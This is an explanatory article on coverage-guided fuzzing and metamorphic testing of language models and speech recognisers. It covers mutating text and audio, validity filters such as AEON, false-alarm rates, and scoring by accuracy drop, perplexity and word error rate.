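# Coverage-guided generation and selection of adversarial test inputs for language and speech models

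## Testing a model by mutating inputs and keeping the useful ones

Coverage-guided testing is an automated search for inputs that make software fail. A program starts from ordinary inputs, makes small changes to them, runs the software on each result, and keeps a changed input if it causes a failure or exercises a part of the software that no earlier input reached. It then makes further changes to the inputs it kept. Software engineers call this method fuzzing and have used it on conventional programs for more than a decade. Since about 2017, researchers have adapted it to neural networks, first to image classifiers and more recently to language models and speech recognisers, which turn audio into text.

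Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled examples. These sets are expensive to build and contain few of the odd inputs on which models tend to fail. Making small changes to existing examples takes almost no effort, and some of the changes produce adversarial test inputs. An adversarial test input is one on which the model under test (the target model) does worse than it should, and it is usually a slight variation on an ordinary input. Nobody can try every possible change, so a search needs a way to choose which results to pursue. One possible criterion is coverage, a count of what the tests so far have exercised. Much of the research on the subject examines how much coverage helps.

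### Fuzzing ordinary programs

Herrera (2024), in *State Space Search in Fuzzing*, traces the term "fuzz testing" to an assignment in Barton Miller's operating-systems class at the University of Wisconsin in 1988. Early fuzzers fed a program large numbers of malformed inputs and recorded only whether it crashed. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which appeared in 2013, made coverage guidance popular. AFL inserts a small piece of code after each branching point, where the program's path depends on the data, to record which way each run went. It saves mutated inputs that crash the program as bug reports, stores those that take a branch no earlier input took for further mutation, and discards the rest.

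In The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing*, a textbook chapter with runnable code, a toy program crashes only on text that begins with "bad!". It checks the first four characters in order and stops at the first mismatch. Starting from the word "good", a fuzzer that mutated inputs without using coverage got no further than the second check in 30,000 attempts. A coverage-guided fuzzer with the same mutations and number of attempts reached the fourth. It stored "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u". Each new input got one check further than the one before, which gave the fuzzer a closer starting point for later mutations.

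SWEN90006's *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a set of university course notes, gives the odds for a similar program. Four random bytes spell "bad!" once in about 4.3 billion tries. A fuzzer that changes one random byte at a time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of turning "good" into "bood" (one in four of picking the first byte, one in 256 of picking the right value), so about 700 tries give it even odds. Once it has stored "bood", finding the next letter takes about as many tries, and the whole word takes a few thousand. The advantage disappears if the program compares all four characters in a single operation. Partial matches then don't increase coverage, so the guided fuzzer does no better than random guessing.

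The method has a long record on real code. By May 2025, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, a free service that runs fuzzers on open-source projects, had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026), who work for Google, put the service's false-alarm rate near zero and contrast it with the high rate they see in reports from AI agents that scan code.

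Coverage is only a proxy for finding bugs. A test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault, because some faults appear only when the data is also wrong in a particular way. Herrera describes a memory error in Mozilla's cryptographic library that went unnoticed for almost ten years, even though fuzzers had covered the vulnerable code well. He also reports that researchers still disagree about how closely coverage correlates with finding bugs.

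### What changes with a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result, called its activation. Software computes these layers as a series of matrix multiplications. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that the branches in such code depend mostly on the matrices' fixed sizes and hardly at all on the numbers inside them. Two very different inputs therefore take the same branches, so a tool like AFL would find no new coverage after the first input or so, even if the network behaved strangely.

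Failures also look different. A network seldom crashes and returns an answer to almost any input, so a failure is usually a wrong answer. Testers use the term "oracle" for the rule that decides whether a test has failed. The oracle is trivial for a crash, but no person has written down the right answer for a newly mutated photograph or sentence.

Researchers have mostly worked around this problem in one of two ways. One is to restrict the search to changes that should not affect the right answer, such as dimming a photograph slightly, and count a failure when the target model's answer changes. This check is only as reliable as the assumption that the right answer stayed the same. The other is to run several models built for the same task and look for disagreement, which needs no labels but misses every mistake that the models share.

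Google's *Coverage guided vs blackbox fuzzing* recommends coverage guidance for programs that are self-contained, return the same result every time and run at least dozens of times a second. For large, slow or unpredictable programs, it recommends fuzzing without coverage. A large language model that generates words partly at random is large, slow and unpredictable, so the success of coverage-guided fuzzing on ordinary code is weak evidence that it will work as well on such a model.

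### From lines of code to neurons

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed measuring test coverage by neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of all neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. They justified the change by showing that, on most of the systems they tested, a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

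Unlike a fuzzer, DeepXplore computes how each small change to an input would alter the models' outputs. It starts with an input that several models classify alike and changes it step by step to make one model disagree with the rest and to activate a neuron that has so far stayed below the threshold. Pei and colleagues ran it on fifteen models for images, driving, PDF files and Android apps and found thousands of wrong behaviours. In one, a driving model steered correctly to the left on a photograph of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. The method suits pixels, whose values can be changed slightly. Testers of language models tend to prefer trying whole changes and observing the results, partly because a word can't be adjusted by small amounts.

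TensorFuzz brought in the fuzzing loop, with its growing store of inputs. Odena and Goodfellow rejected neuron coverage as too easy to fill up. They cited a finding that 25 random images of handwritten digits activated close to 100% of the neurons in a digit classifier. Testers call this saturation, when nearly everything is covered and the measure no longer distinguishes novel inputs from familiar ones. TensorFuzz instead stores the activations from each input it keeps, and counts a new input as novel if its activations are more than a set distance from the nearest stored ones.

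Most of their trials used digit images, but one used text. They trained a small network to write in the style of Shakespeare one character at a time, then added, deleted or replaced single characters in its prompt to try to make it produce words from a list of ten banned ones. In 24 hours, the guided search produced six of the ten words and a random search produced one. Both searches also made the network repeat itself, the other fault they were looking for. Each search was run once, so the result is only suggestive.

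Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, built a fuller loop for images, with eight kinds of change (such as brightness, blur and rotation), a check that the picture had not changed too much, and a choice of six coverage measures. They ran it on seven image classifiers. The results on one of these, ResNet-20, show what the stored inputs contribute. The search that used plain neuron coverage found no failures, while the other five measures each led to between 6,100 and 7,900. Neuron coverage had stopped rising after 24 batches of images, so the search stored nothing more. From then on, every new image was only one cautious change away from an old one, which was rarely enough to fool the classifier.

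These methods are still usually tested on images. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) compare 84 set-ups of a modified DeepHunter, all on four image datasets. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found only two earlier lines of work on neuron coverage that dealt with text, mostly with older and simpler networks than today's.

### Language models and speech recognisers

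A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. The older design, the recurrent network, processes tokens one at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and that holds what the network retains of the text so far. The Shakespeare network in TensorFuzz was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network that retains information over longer stretches. Odena and Goodfellow measured its coverage by its hidden state at the end of the opening text.

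Most current language models are transformers. A transformer passes tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates the numbers for each token with information from the others, weighted by relevance. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different weightings, so one may link a pronoun to its noun while another links a verb to its object. A small network of ordinary neurons then processes each token's numbers further. The resulting numbers are also called a hidden state, and a transformer has one for every token at every layer. Some transformers, such as BERT, read a whole text at once and suit tasks like classification. Others, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA, write text one token at a time, and T5 combines a reading part with a writing part.

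A "neuron" has no obvious definition in such a model, and the choice of definition affects every count. Ren and colleagues include the outputs of the attention heads and of the small networks that follow them, but leave out the intermediate numbers used to compute the attention weights.

A speech recogniser transcribes spoken words into writing (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). It typically cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures the strength of different frequencies in each slice, and feeds the sequence of measurements to a recurrent network or a transformer that produces the text. Such models are easier to test than chatbots in one respect, because a tester can add traffic noise to a recording without changing its words, so the existing correct transcript is still the right answer. But a transcript can be wrong in one word or in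 every word, so a pass or fail verdict loses a good deal of information.

### The loop in five steps

Searches of this kind pick an input, mutate it, check the result, score it and measure its coverage, and then keep or discard it. Suppose the target model labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and one review reads "The waiter was kind and the soup was hot." The model correctly labels it positive. (The example and its figures are made up.)

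1. The program picks this sentence from the queue, its list of stored inputs waiting for mutation. An input from which the search makes new ones is a seed. The first seeds are normally inputs that the model gets right, since, as Vekariya and colleagues observe, an input that already fails needs no fuzzer to find it.

2. It mutates the seed. One mutation replaces "kind" with "friendly", and another replaces "hot" with "cold".

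3. It checks the candidates. The sentence about cold soup has to go, because a reader might no longer call the review positive, and the label that came with the seed would then prove nothing. With images a limit on the change in pixels does part of this work. Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione (2019), in *CAGFuzz*, object that such a limit keeps two pictures looking alike without making sure that they show the same thing, and they use a separate network to compare content. In text the problem is worse, since one short word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

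4. It runs the model on the sentence with "friendly" and takes two readings. The label is still positive, but the model's confidence has dropped from 98% to 80%. A number like this, for how badly an input makes the model do, is the score. The coverage criterion, the rule that says what to count, supplies the other reading: the sentence has activated three neurons that no earlier input had. Those three are its coverage gain. This reading can be expensive. On average over the four image datasets of Vekariya and colleagues, a complete search took about 128 minutes with the cheapest criterion and more than two days with the slowest.

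5. It applies its retention rule, which decides whether to report a candidate, queue it or throw it away. The model has not failed, so there is nothing to report, but the sentence has reached something new and joins the queue.

Some rounds later, the program picks the "friendly" sentence and a mutation misspells the word as "freindly". A human reader would barely notice, but the model now labels the sentence "negative". The oracle checks that the seed's label stays the same after a typing error, so it counts a failure, and the program saves the sentence as an adversarial test input. DeepHunter does not put failing inputs back into the store, so it would not mutate this sentence again, whereas TensorFuzz can both report an input and mutate it again.

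It is harder to tell whether the stored sentence helped than it was with "bad!". There, an input had to pass the first check before it could reach the second, so any new coverage was a step towards the crash. In a network, activating three new neurons doesn't necessarily bring a sentence closer to a wrong answer than the one it came from.

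## Producing test text and speech, and rejecting invalid cases

In the restaurant example, the sentence about cold soup clearly had to be rejected. But real searches make thousands of edits that nobody reads, and people who later review the reported failures often find that the error was in the test rather than the target model.

### Editing text

Testers call the assumption behind a mutation a metamorphic relation. It pairs a relation between two inputs with the relation that should then hold between the outputs. For a model f and inputs x₁ and x₂:

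R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, a sentiment classifier should give both the same label. The test reports a failure when x₂ is a paraphrase but the labels differ. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) give an example in which GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It answered "neutral" for the original and "entailment" for a paraphrase. The two answers can't both be right, but it takes a person to tell that "neutral" was correct.

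Here are six common mutations, each applied to the restaurant review.

| Mutation | Result | When the right answer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Character edit | The waiter was kidn and the soup was hot. | The typing error makes a different real word, such as "soap" for "soup" |
| Synonym replacement | The waiter was friendly and the soup was hot. | The word has several senses, and the synonym fits the wrong one |
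| Insertion | The waiter was very kind and the soup was hot. | The new word reverses or weakens the claim, such as "hardly" |
| Deletion | The waiter was kind and soup was hot. | The missing word is "not", or the one that carried the opinion |
| Tense change | The waiter is kind and the soup is hot. | The task depends on when something happened |
| Repetition | The waiter was kind and the soup was hot. | The task involves counting or length |

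Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and found 44 that specified relations of this kind, with 191 relations in total across 24 language tasks. In most, the output should stay the same, but in some it should change, for example when the edit introduces an antonym or a negation. A few specify the direction of the change. For example, replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark should make a sentiment verdict stronger. The expected result depends on the task as well as the edit. A change of tense should alter the answer in question answering but not in sentiment analysis. A few relations look risky for almost any task, such as the assumption that removing whole sentences leaves the answer equivalent.

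Replacing words gives a search far more options than it can try. A ten-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allow about 300,000 single replacements, so programs need a source of likely candidates. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) compares four techniques that find candidates in different ways. The first looks for words with similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. The second technique hides a word and has the language model BERT fill the gap, the third looks words up in a knowledge graph of meanings, and the fourth, Checklist, applies fixed rules such as expanding contractions or changing names. RNN-Test, a tool for recurrent networks, also uses embeddings in its last step, when it chooses the real word nearest to an embedding it has computed.

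Filling gaps with BERT is convenient, but the model chooses words that fit the context, and these can change the meaning of the original. For example, "kind" and "rude" both fit after "the waiter was". In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the technique changed the opening of a review from "I went to Danny's" to "My gone to work".

Character edits are less likely to change the meaning, since people can read past most typing errors. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies whether two questions are equivalent. Changing "How" to "Htow" did not change its output, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did, even though a reader would easily understand both.

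Adding grammatical errors also seems fairly unlikely to change an example's correct label. In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020), two of the authors labelled 200 examples before and after a program added errors that fooled BERT. They gave about 88% of the examples the same label both times. On one of the two datasets, the original annotators had agreed with each other only about 92% of the time, so ordinary disagreement could explain many of the changed labels.

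The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Chan and Keung duplicated text and replaced abbreviations to test models that moderate posts on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers. Other testers build prompts from templates of chosen features instead of editing seeds.

### How often an edit changes the right answer

A false alarm occurs when a mutation changes the correct answer and the target model gives the new answer, but the test marks it wrong because it is compared with the old one. An input that no person could understand also counts as a false alarm, since it has no correct answer to compare with.

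Huang and colleagues measured how common false alarms were. They ran their four techniques on 400 texts from each of five datasets, which covered sentiment, inference between sentences and equivalence of questions. The 8,000 mutated texts produced 3,262 reported failures in BERT-based models. The researchers then drew 100 of these failures per dataset and had three people judge each one.

The judges gave 44% of these 500 cases a different label from the one the test expected. If the sample is typical, about 1,800 of the 3,262 reports were real failures. (The paper gives 1,435, but that is 44% of the total, which is the number of false alarms.) The judges also found that 71% of the cases didn't keep the original meaning and 57% didn't read naturally. Only 15% both kept the meaning and read naturally.

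The gap between 71% and 44% comes from edits that change the meaning without changing the answer. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a review says someone watched a film at home and found it nice. Changing "home" to "cinema" leaves the sentiment positive, but reverses the answer if the task is to judge whether the sentence contradicts "I went out for the movie". A validity check therefore has to suit the task, and a general similarity measure can only approximate such a check.

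The problem persists with newer target models because it lies in the tests. Cho and colleagues put 36 of their relations into a program called LLMorph and ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. LLMorph reported a failure in 18% of the tests on average. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same group, reports rates of up to 80% for individual relations.

The team checked 937 of the reported failures by hand. Their paper gives a "true positive (FP) rate" of around 60%, which means about 40% of the reports were false alarms if "FP" is the mistake, or about 60% if "true positive" is. Even 40% is close to what Huang and colleagues found three years earlier. Using a language model to write the mutated inputs did not eliminate false alarms either.

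A success rate, the share of generated inputs that cause a failure, means little without a check that those inputs are valid. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes reporting a "real" success rate next to the automatic one, counting only the cases where human judges agree that the meaning survived. Human judgments are expensive to obtain, and most searches rely on automatic filters instead.

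### Four automatic filters and their errors

The most common filter converts the seed and the candidate into embeddings, which are lists of numbers a and b, and rejects the candidate if their cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), falls below a threshold. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. This filter can accept invalid candidates because words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts and so can have similar embeddings. Huang and colleagues found a similarity of 0.846 between BERT's embeddings of "reject" and "accept", and 0.978 between those of "Tom" and "Jack". In a long text, a single replacement can also change the meaning but barely change the score, because nearly all the words stay the same.

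Grammar checkers such as LanguageTool, which has thousands of hand-written rules for English, catch candidates that no careful writer would produce. They can't detect whether a grammatical sentence has kept its original meaning, so "The soup was cold" passes whatever the original sentence said. They also reject deliberate typing errors, which the tester may want to try.

The third filter uses the perplexity of a reference model, a language model that is separate from the target model and serves only to judge how natural a text is. For a text of N tokens:

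perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

P is the probability that the reference model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Odd wording has low probabilities and therefore high perplexity, and the filter discards texts whose perplexity is above a set limit. Like a grammar check, it accepts fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. It can also penalise unusual names, technical terms and dialect that people understand.

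The fourth filter measures how close a changed speech recording is to the original. PESQ, a standard measure from telephone engineering, gives a score that tracks how people rate sound quality, but it doesn't identify words. Altering one consonant can change "light" to "night" while leaving nearly all of the recording the same, and background noise can lower the score of a recording that listeners still understand easily.

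Huang and colleagues based their own text filter, AEON, on the first and third of these methods. AEON compares the embeddings of the whole text and of a five-token window around each edit, so that a single changed word still affects the score of a long text. The final similarity score is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.7 for the whole text, 0.2 for the average across windows and 0.1 for the least similar window. To measure naturalness, AEON hides each token in turn and records the probability BERT assigns to it based on the words on both sides. It then combines the lowest probability with the average.

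AEON's naturalness and similarity checks complement each other. One mutation changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" of filmmaking to "a terrible, naturally dramatic piece". The new sentence is fluent and narrowly passed the naturalness check, scoring 0.22 against a threshold of 0.21. AEON rejected it because its similarity to the original was 0.58, below the required 0.87.

AEON cut the share of false alarms among reported failures from 44% to 26.2% of those that remained. This saves developers a lot of reading, but they will still encounter false alarms. AEON is moderately good at measuring whether a case keeps the meaning of its seed. Given one case that people thought consistent with its seed and one that they didn't, it ranks the pair correctly about 74% of the time. A threshold on such a score will therefore accept some invalid cases and reject some valid ones.

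In the same study, Huang and colleagues tested whether neuron activity could reveal that a mutation had changed a text's meaning. They counted the neurons that were among the most active quarter of their layer for the mutated text but not for the original. On pairs of questions from the website Quora, this count had an average precision of 0.67, against 0.56 for AEON (1 would be perfect), but AEON did better on the other four datasets. Some of the new neuron activity a mutation causes may therefore come from a change in meaning. A coverage-guided search, which rewards new activity, could drift towards invalid inputs unless it filters candidates before measuring their coverage.

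### Stricter filters leave fewer failures

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, published two years before AEON, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) proposed four constraints to define a valid adversarial text. They illustrated them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and "I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar. A heavily misspelled version breaks the third constraint because it shares too few characters with the original. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but breaks the fourth because a reader would suspect that someone had altered the line.

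Not every test needs all four constraints. Someone testing how a model handles typing errors can't require correct spelling, and a developer looking for bugs may not care whether a reader would notice the edit. Preserving the meaning is the hardest constraint to drop, because the expected answer usually depends on it.

Morris and colleagues then examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that replace words with synonyms and had high reported success rates. Human judges rated whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors than in the original text in 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Judges could tell TextFooler's film reviews from real ones 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

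The researchers next built a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between whole sentences, and added a grammar check with LanguageTool. They had chosen the two thresholds by asking people at what point the changes preserved the meaning. People's ratings of how well the meaning was preserved rose to about 4 on all three datasets they judged. The success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

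This shows how much a reported success rate can depend on the filter. It doesn't prove that all the lost failures were false alarms, since a requirement of 0.98 must also exclude some harmless edits. On film reviews, the strict program succeeded 10.6% of the time. Removing only the word-similarity check raised this to 52.9%, and removing only the sentence-similarity check raised it to 28.7%. Removing only the grammar check raised it to just 11.6%, so that check excluded little that the other two didn't.

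Filters can also distort comparisons between searches. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but the advantage came from accepting worse candidates. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same filters, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, with 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict filters and 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose ones, though it needed more than 40 times as many runs of the target model. Trials of coverage guidance can be distorted in the same way if the guided and unguided searches use different validity checks.

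Invalid cases do further harm if developers use them for training. Huang and colleagues took mutated film reviews that a model had misclassified and added them to its training data. Models trained on the cases that AEON ranked highest were more accurate, and harder to fool, than models trained on a random selection. Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy, while training on the much smaller set from their strict version raised it a little. Neither set made the model noticeably harder to fool.

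### Altering recordings

A digital recording is a list of numbers that trace the sound wave, typically 16,000 per second for speech. The simplest mutations are arithmetic on this list. Adding a recording of traffic or chatter creates background noise, and multiplying every number by the same amount changes the volume. Playing the samples faster or slower changes the speed (and the pitch, unless the program corrects for it). A filter weakens some frequencies, as an old telephone line does. Adding delayed and fading copies of the sound imitates the echo of a room.

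Several testing tools use such changes. *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?* (Lau, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes ASRTest, which alters speech characteristics and adds noise and reverberation, and mentions DeepCruiser, which has eight transformations, including changes of speed. Another tool, AequeVox, tests fairness, and its developers found that recognisers were more robust to added noise when the speaker was a man.

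The original transcript of an altered recording remains correct only while a listener can still make out the words. Loud enough noise will make any recogniser fail, so the tester needs to limit each change. A limit that suits a clear studio voice may be too high for a mumbled phone call. Altering recordings also can't produce a sentence or a voice that wasn't in the original collection.

### Speech made from text

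A text-to-speech program removes the need for recordings. The tester gives it a sentence, runs the audio through the target model, and compares the transcript with the sentence. CrossASR, a tool from 2020, does this with several recognisers. If the target model gets the sentence wrong and at least one other recogniser gets it right, CrossASR counts a failure. If they all get it wrong, it leaves the case undecided, because the synthetic speech may have caused the errors.

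Lau and colleagues tested whether failures found this way also occur with human voices. They took 9,925 sentences from LJ Speech, which contains recordings of a single reader, and 12,000 from LibriSpeech, which contains audiobook recordings. Four text-to-speech programs each converted every sentence to speech, and five recognisers transcribed both the synthetic and the human versions. They counted a recogniser's failure on a synthetic version as a false alarm if the same recogniser transcribed the human version correctly and at least one other recogniser also failed on the synthetic version.

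The recognisers did much worse on synthetic speech, with an average word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct transcript) of 0.27, against 0.10 for human speech. Across all combinations, about a quarter of the synthetic tests were false alarms, with the share ranging from 13% for Vosk to 34% for Wav2vec2. Vosk's low figure is misleading because Vosk transcribed many of the human LibriSpeech recordings wrongly, and those cases can't count as false alarms.

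Lau and colleagues sometimes describe these percentages as shares of the failed tests, but their counts show that the percentages are shares of all the tests. The share among reported failures, which developers would care about, must have been higher.

The rate of false alarms depended heavily on the text-to-speech program. False alarms occurred in 17% of tests with Google's program, 24% with GlowTTS, and 32% with eSpeak, an older program with a robotic voice. Five of the researchers rated the quality of ten clips from each program on a scale of 1 to 5. Google's program and GlowTTS both averaged 4.6, and eSpeak averaged 1.6. Even a voice that people rate highly can therefore cause errors that a human speaker would not.

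The researchers also listened to 500 false alarms to find the causes. Often the synthetic voice had dropped a sound, turning "officers" into "offices" or "asked" into "ask". Other errors involved homophones, such as "toll" and "tole", or names with more than one pronunciation. The dropped sounds are clearly faults in the test, but the homophones are harder to classify, since a recogniser should work out from context that a meat seller pays a toll. The study counts a failure as a false alarm if it did not recur with a human voice, whether or not a listener could have understood the synthetic one.

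Lau and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network to predict from the text alone which sentences cause false alarms. They ran each sentence through 20 combinations of voice and recogniser, and labelled it a problem if more than ten produced a false alarm. On sentences the network had not seen, 98.3% of those it flagged were problems, and it caught 96.4% of the problem sentences. These figures are high, but the test sentences came from the same two collections as the training sentences, and the labels came from the same voices and recognisers. A tester using a newer voice would have to relabel the sentences.

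### Searching inside a speech generator

A newer approach changes the speech while the generator is producing it. Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, call their method GATAS. It uses StyleTTS2, a text-to-speech model that represents each phoneme (a single speech sound) in a sentence by 512 numbers before turning them into audio. GATAS blends these numbers with random ones that have the same mean and spread:

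h′ = (1 − κ) ⊙ h_original + κ ⊙ h_noise

The vector κ holds one weight between 0 and 1 for each phoneme, and ⊙ means that each weight applies to all 512 numbers of its phoneme. A weight of 0 leaves the phoneme unchanged, and a weight of 1 replaces its numbers entirely with random ones. For a sentence with 30 phonemes, the search therefore adjusts 30 weights instead of 15,360 numbers. StyleTTS2 then turns the blend into audio. Because StyleTTS2 has learned to generate speech, the result tends to sound like a slightly different pronunciation rather than static.

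GATAS needs only the target model's final transcript. It has no access to the model's neurons or probabilities, and it doesn't measure coverage. The search tries to minimise two quantities:

- The first is the share of the sentence's content words that survive in the transcript. GATAS ignores words like "the" and "on" and treats forms such as "slide" and "sliding" as the same word. A value of 0 means that every content word is gone.
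- The second is the distance in sound from the unaltered synthetic recording, computed as 1 minus a PESQ score that the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

An evolutionary algorithm handles the trade-off by keeping 100 sets of weights at a time and mutating them for up to 100 generations. An archive holds every candidate that no other candidate beats on both quantities. The search stops early once it finds a recording that loses at least half the content words and has a PESQ score of roughly 3.5 or better on the original scale (maximum 4.5).

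The target model was Whisper tiny, a small version of OpenAI's speech recogniser, set to always return the same transcript for the same audio. The seeds were the first 100 of the Harvard Sentences, a standard set of short English sentences with a balanced mix of speech sounds. The researchers compared GATAS with three other methods. Waveform uses the same search as GATAS but blends the finished recording with random noise. SMACK varies rhythm and intonation and, like Waveform, has access only to the target model's outputs. Its designers built it to make older recognisers produce particular transcripts, so the researchers had to adapt it. PGD has full access to the target model and uses it to calculate which small changes to the audio will cause the most transcription error.

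Ten people rated 50 clips from 1 to 5 on sound quality and on the coherence of the spoken content. Ten clips came from each method, and ten were unaltered.

| Method | Access to target model | Transcript changed | Sound quality | Coherence | Average runs of target model | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered synthetic speech | – | – | 4.92 | 4.01 | – | – |
| GATAS | Transcripts only | 98% | 4.81 | 3.86 | 5,067 | 222 s |
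| Waveform | Transcripts only | 99% | 1.24 | 1.33 | 7,039 | 362 s |
| SMACK | Transcripts only | 100% | 1.31 | 1.57 | 300 | 224 s |
| PGD | Full | 100% | 3.73 | 3.98 | 200 | 16 s |

All four methods nearly always changed the transcript, so the ratings distinguish them. Waveform and SMACK mostly succeeded by ruining the recording, so their success rates provide almost no evidence about the recogniser. The most informative comparison is between GATAS and Waveform, because they use the same search algorithm and objectives and differ only in what they mutate. PGD was about as coherent as GATAS and 14 times faster, but its recordings sounded worse and it needs access that testers of a commercial recogniser don't have.

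The 98% includes any change in the transcript, even one too small to meet the search's stopping rule. GATAS also altered the meaning of transcripts less than the other methods, with an average distance between sentence embeddings of 0.44, against 0.87 for PGD. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues treat the smaller distance as an advantage because they take it as a sign of controlled errors, but the search was meant to change the meaning as much as possible.

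A more serious problem is that GATAS may change the correct transcript. It alters speech sounds, and enough alteration turns one word into another. Whisper transcribed "a grand season for hikes" as "a grand Caesar for Heiks", and "a pound of sugar" as "a town of Shubber". If listeners also heard "town", Whisper transcribed that word correctly and the failure is a false alarm. The human ratings can't settle this, because the raters judged how clear and coherent the clips were but did not write down the words, and a clip can remain clear and coherent after a word changes.

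Having a few people transcribe the clips would answer that question. The experiment used only one synthetic voice and one small recogniser, and it did not test whether the failures also occur with human speech.

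## Scoring an input by accuracy drop, perplexity or word error rate

Once a candidate passes the validity checks, the search runs the target model on it and scores how badly the model did. Which measure it uses depends on the model's output. A classifier gives a label with a probability, and a language model gives a probability for every token of a text. A speech recogniser or translation model produces whole sentences, which may be almost right.

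### Accuracy drop

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels 92% of a set of reviews correctly, but only 71% of the same reviews after mutation. Its accuracy has dropped by 21 percentage points, which is 22.8% of its original accuracy (21 ÷ 92).

Both figures describe a whole set of inputs, so gains and losses within the set cancel out. If a model gets a net 21 more of 100 reviews wrong, it may have failed on 21 new ones, or failed on 25 and corrected 4 earlier mistakes. The figures are even less informative for a set that a search has assembled. If the search keeps only failing inputs, the model's accuracy on them is 0% however robust it is.

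A single input has no accuracy drop, since the model either labels it correctly or doesn't. Searches therefore often use the lost probability of the right label:

lost probability = P(right label | seed) − P(right label | candidate)

In the restaurant example, replacing "kind" with "friendly" cut the model's confidence in "positive" from 98% to 80%, so the candidate scores 0.18. This score measures how far the model moved towards a failure, not whether it failed, and the model still labels the "friendly" sentence correctly. A candidate that cuts confidence in the correct label from 51% to 49% scores only 0.02, but it changes the answer when there are two possible labels. The tester also needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't return.

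### Perplexity

Perplexity has already come up as a filter for unnatural wording, computed with a separate reference model. As a score, it uses the target model's own probabilities for a text that the model ought to find likely, such as the correct answer to a question. Without the logarithms, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If the correct answer has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Suppose a mutation then adds a typing error to the question, and the probabilities for the same answer become 0.5, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.03125. The product falls to 1/4,096 and the perplexity doubles to 8.

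The perplexity of the answer can rise even when the model would still answer correctly, because the model may have shifted probability to a different wording of the same answer. The perplexity of the mutated question is even weaker evidence of an error, because a misspelling raises it for almost any language model.

Averaging also hides single unlikely tokens. In a 20-token answer where every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If one token's probability falls to about 1 in 1,000, the perplexity rises only to 2.7, even if the answer depends on that token. A tester also cannot safely compare two models by perplexity per token if the models split text into tokens differently.

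### Word error rate

Word error rate compares a transcript with the correct one by counting the word substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separate them, and dividing by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

A program first lines up the two texts so that the total number of errors is as small as possible. Here is a command to a smart speaker and what a recogniser made of it:

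| Correct transcript | turn | off | the | kitchen | light | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's output | turn | of | the | kitchen | lights | please |
| Error | | substitution | | | substitution | insertion |

Two substitutions and one insertion over five words give 3/5, or 0.6.

Word error rate can exceed 1 because a recogniser can insert any number of words. If someone says "stop" and the recogniser writes "the shop is", it has made one substitution and two insertions. Dividing these three errors by the one word spoken gives a rate of 3.

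A more serious weakness is that word error rate counts every error equally. If the command is "do not turn off the kitchen light", a recogniser scores 1/7 whether it writes "lights" for "light" or drops "not", which reverses the command. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), a study of calls between patients and automated or human doctors, gives a medical example in which "there is some extra bleeding" becomes "there isn't some extra bleeding".

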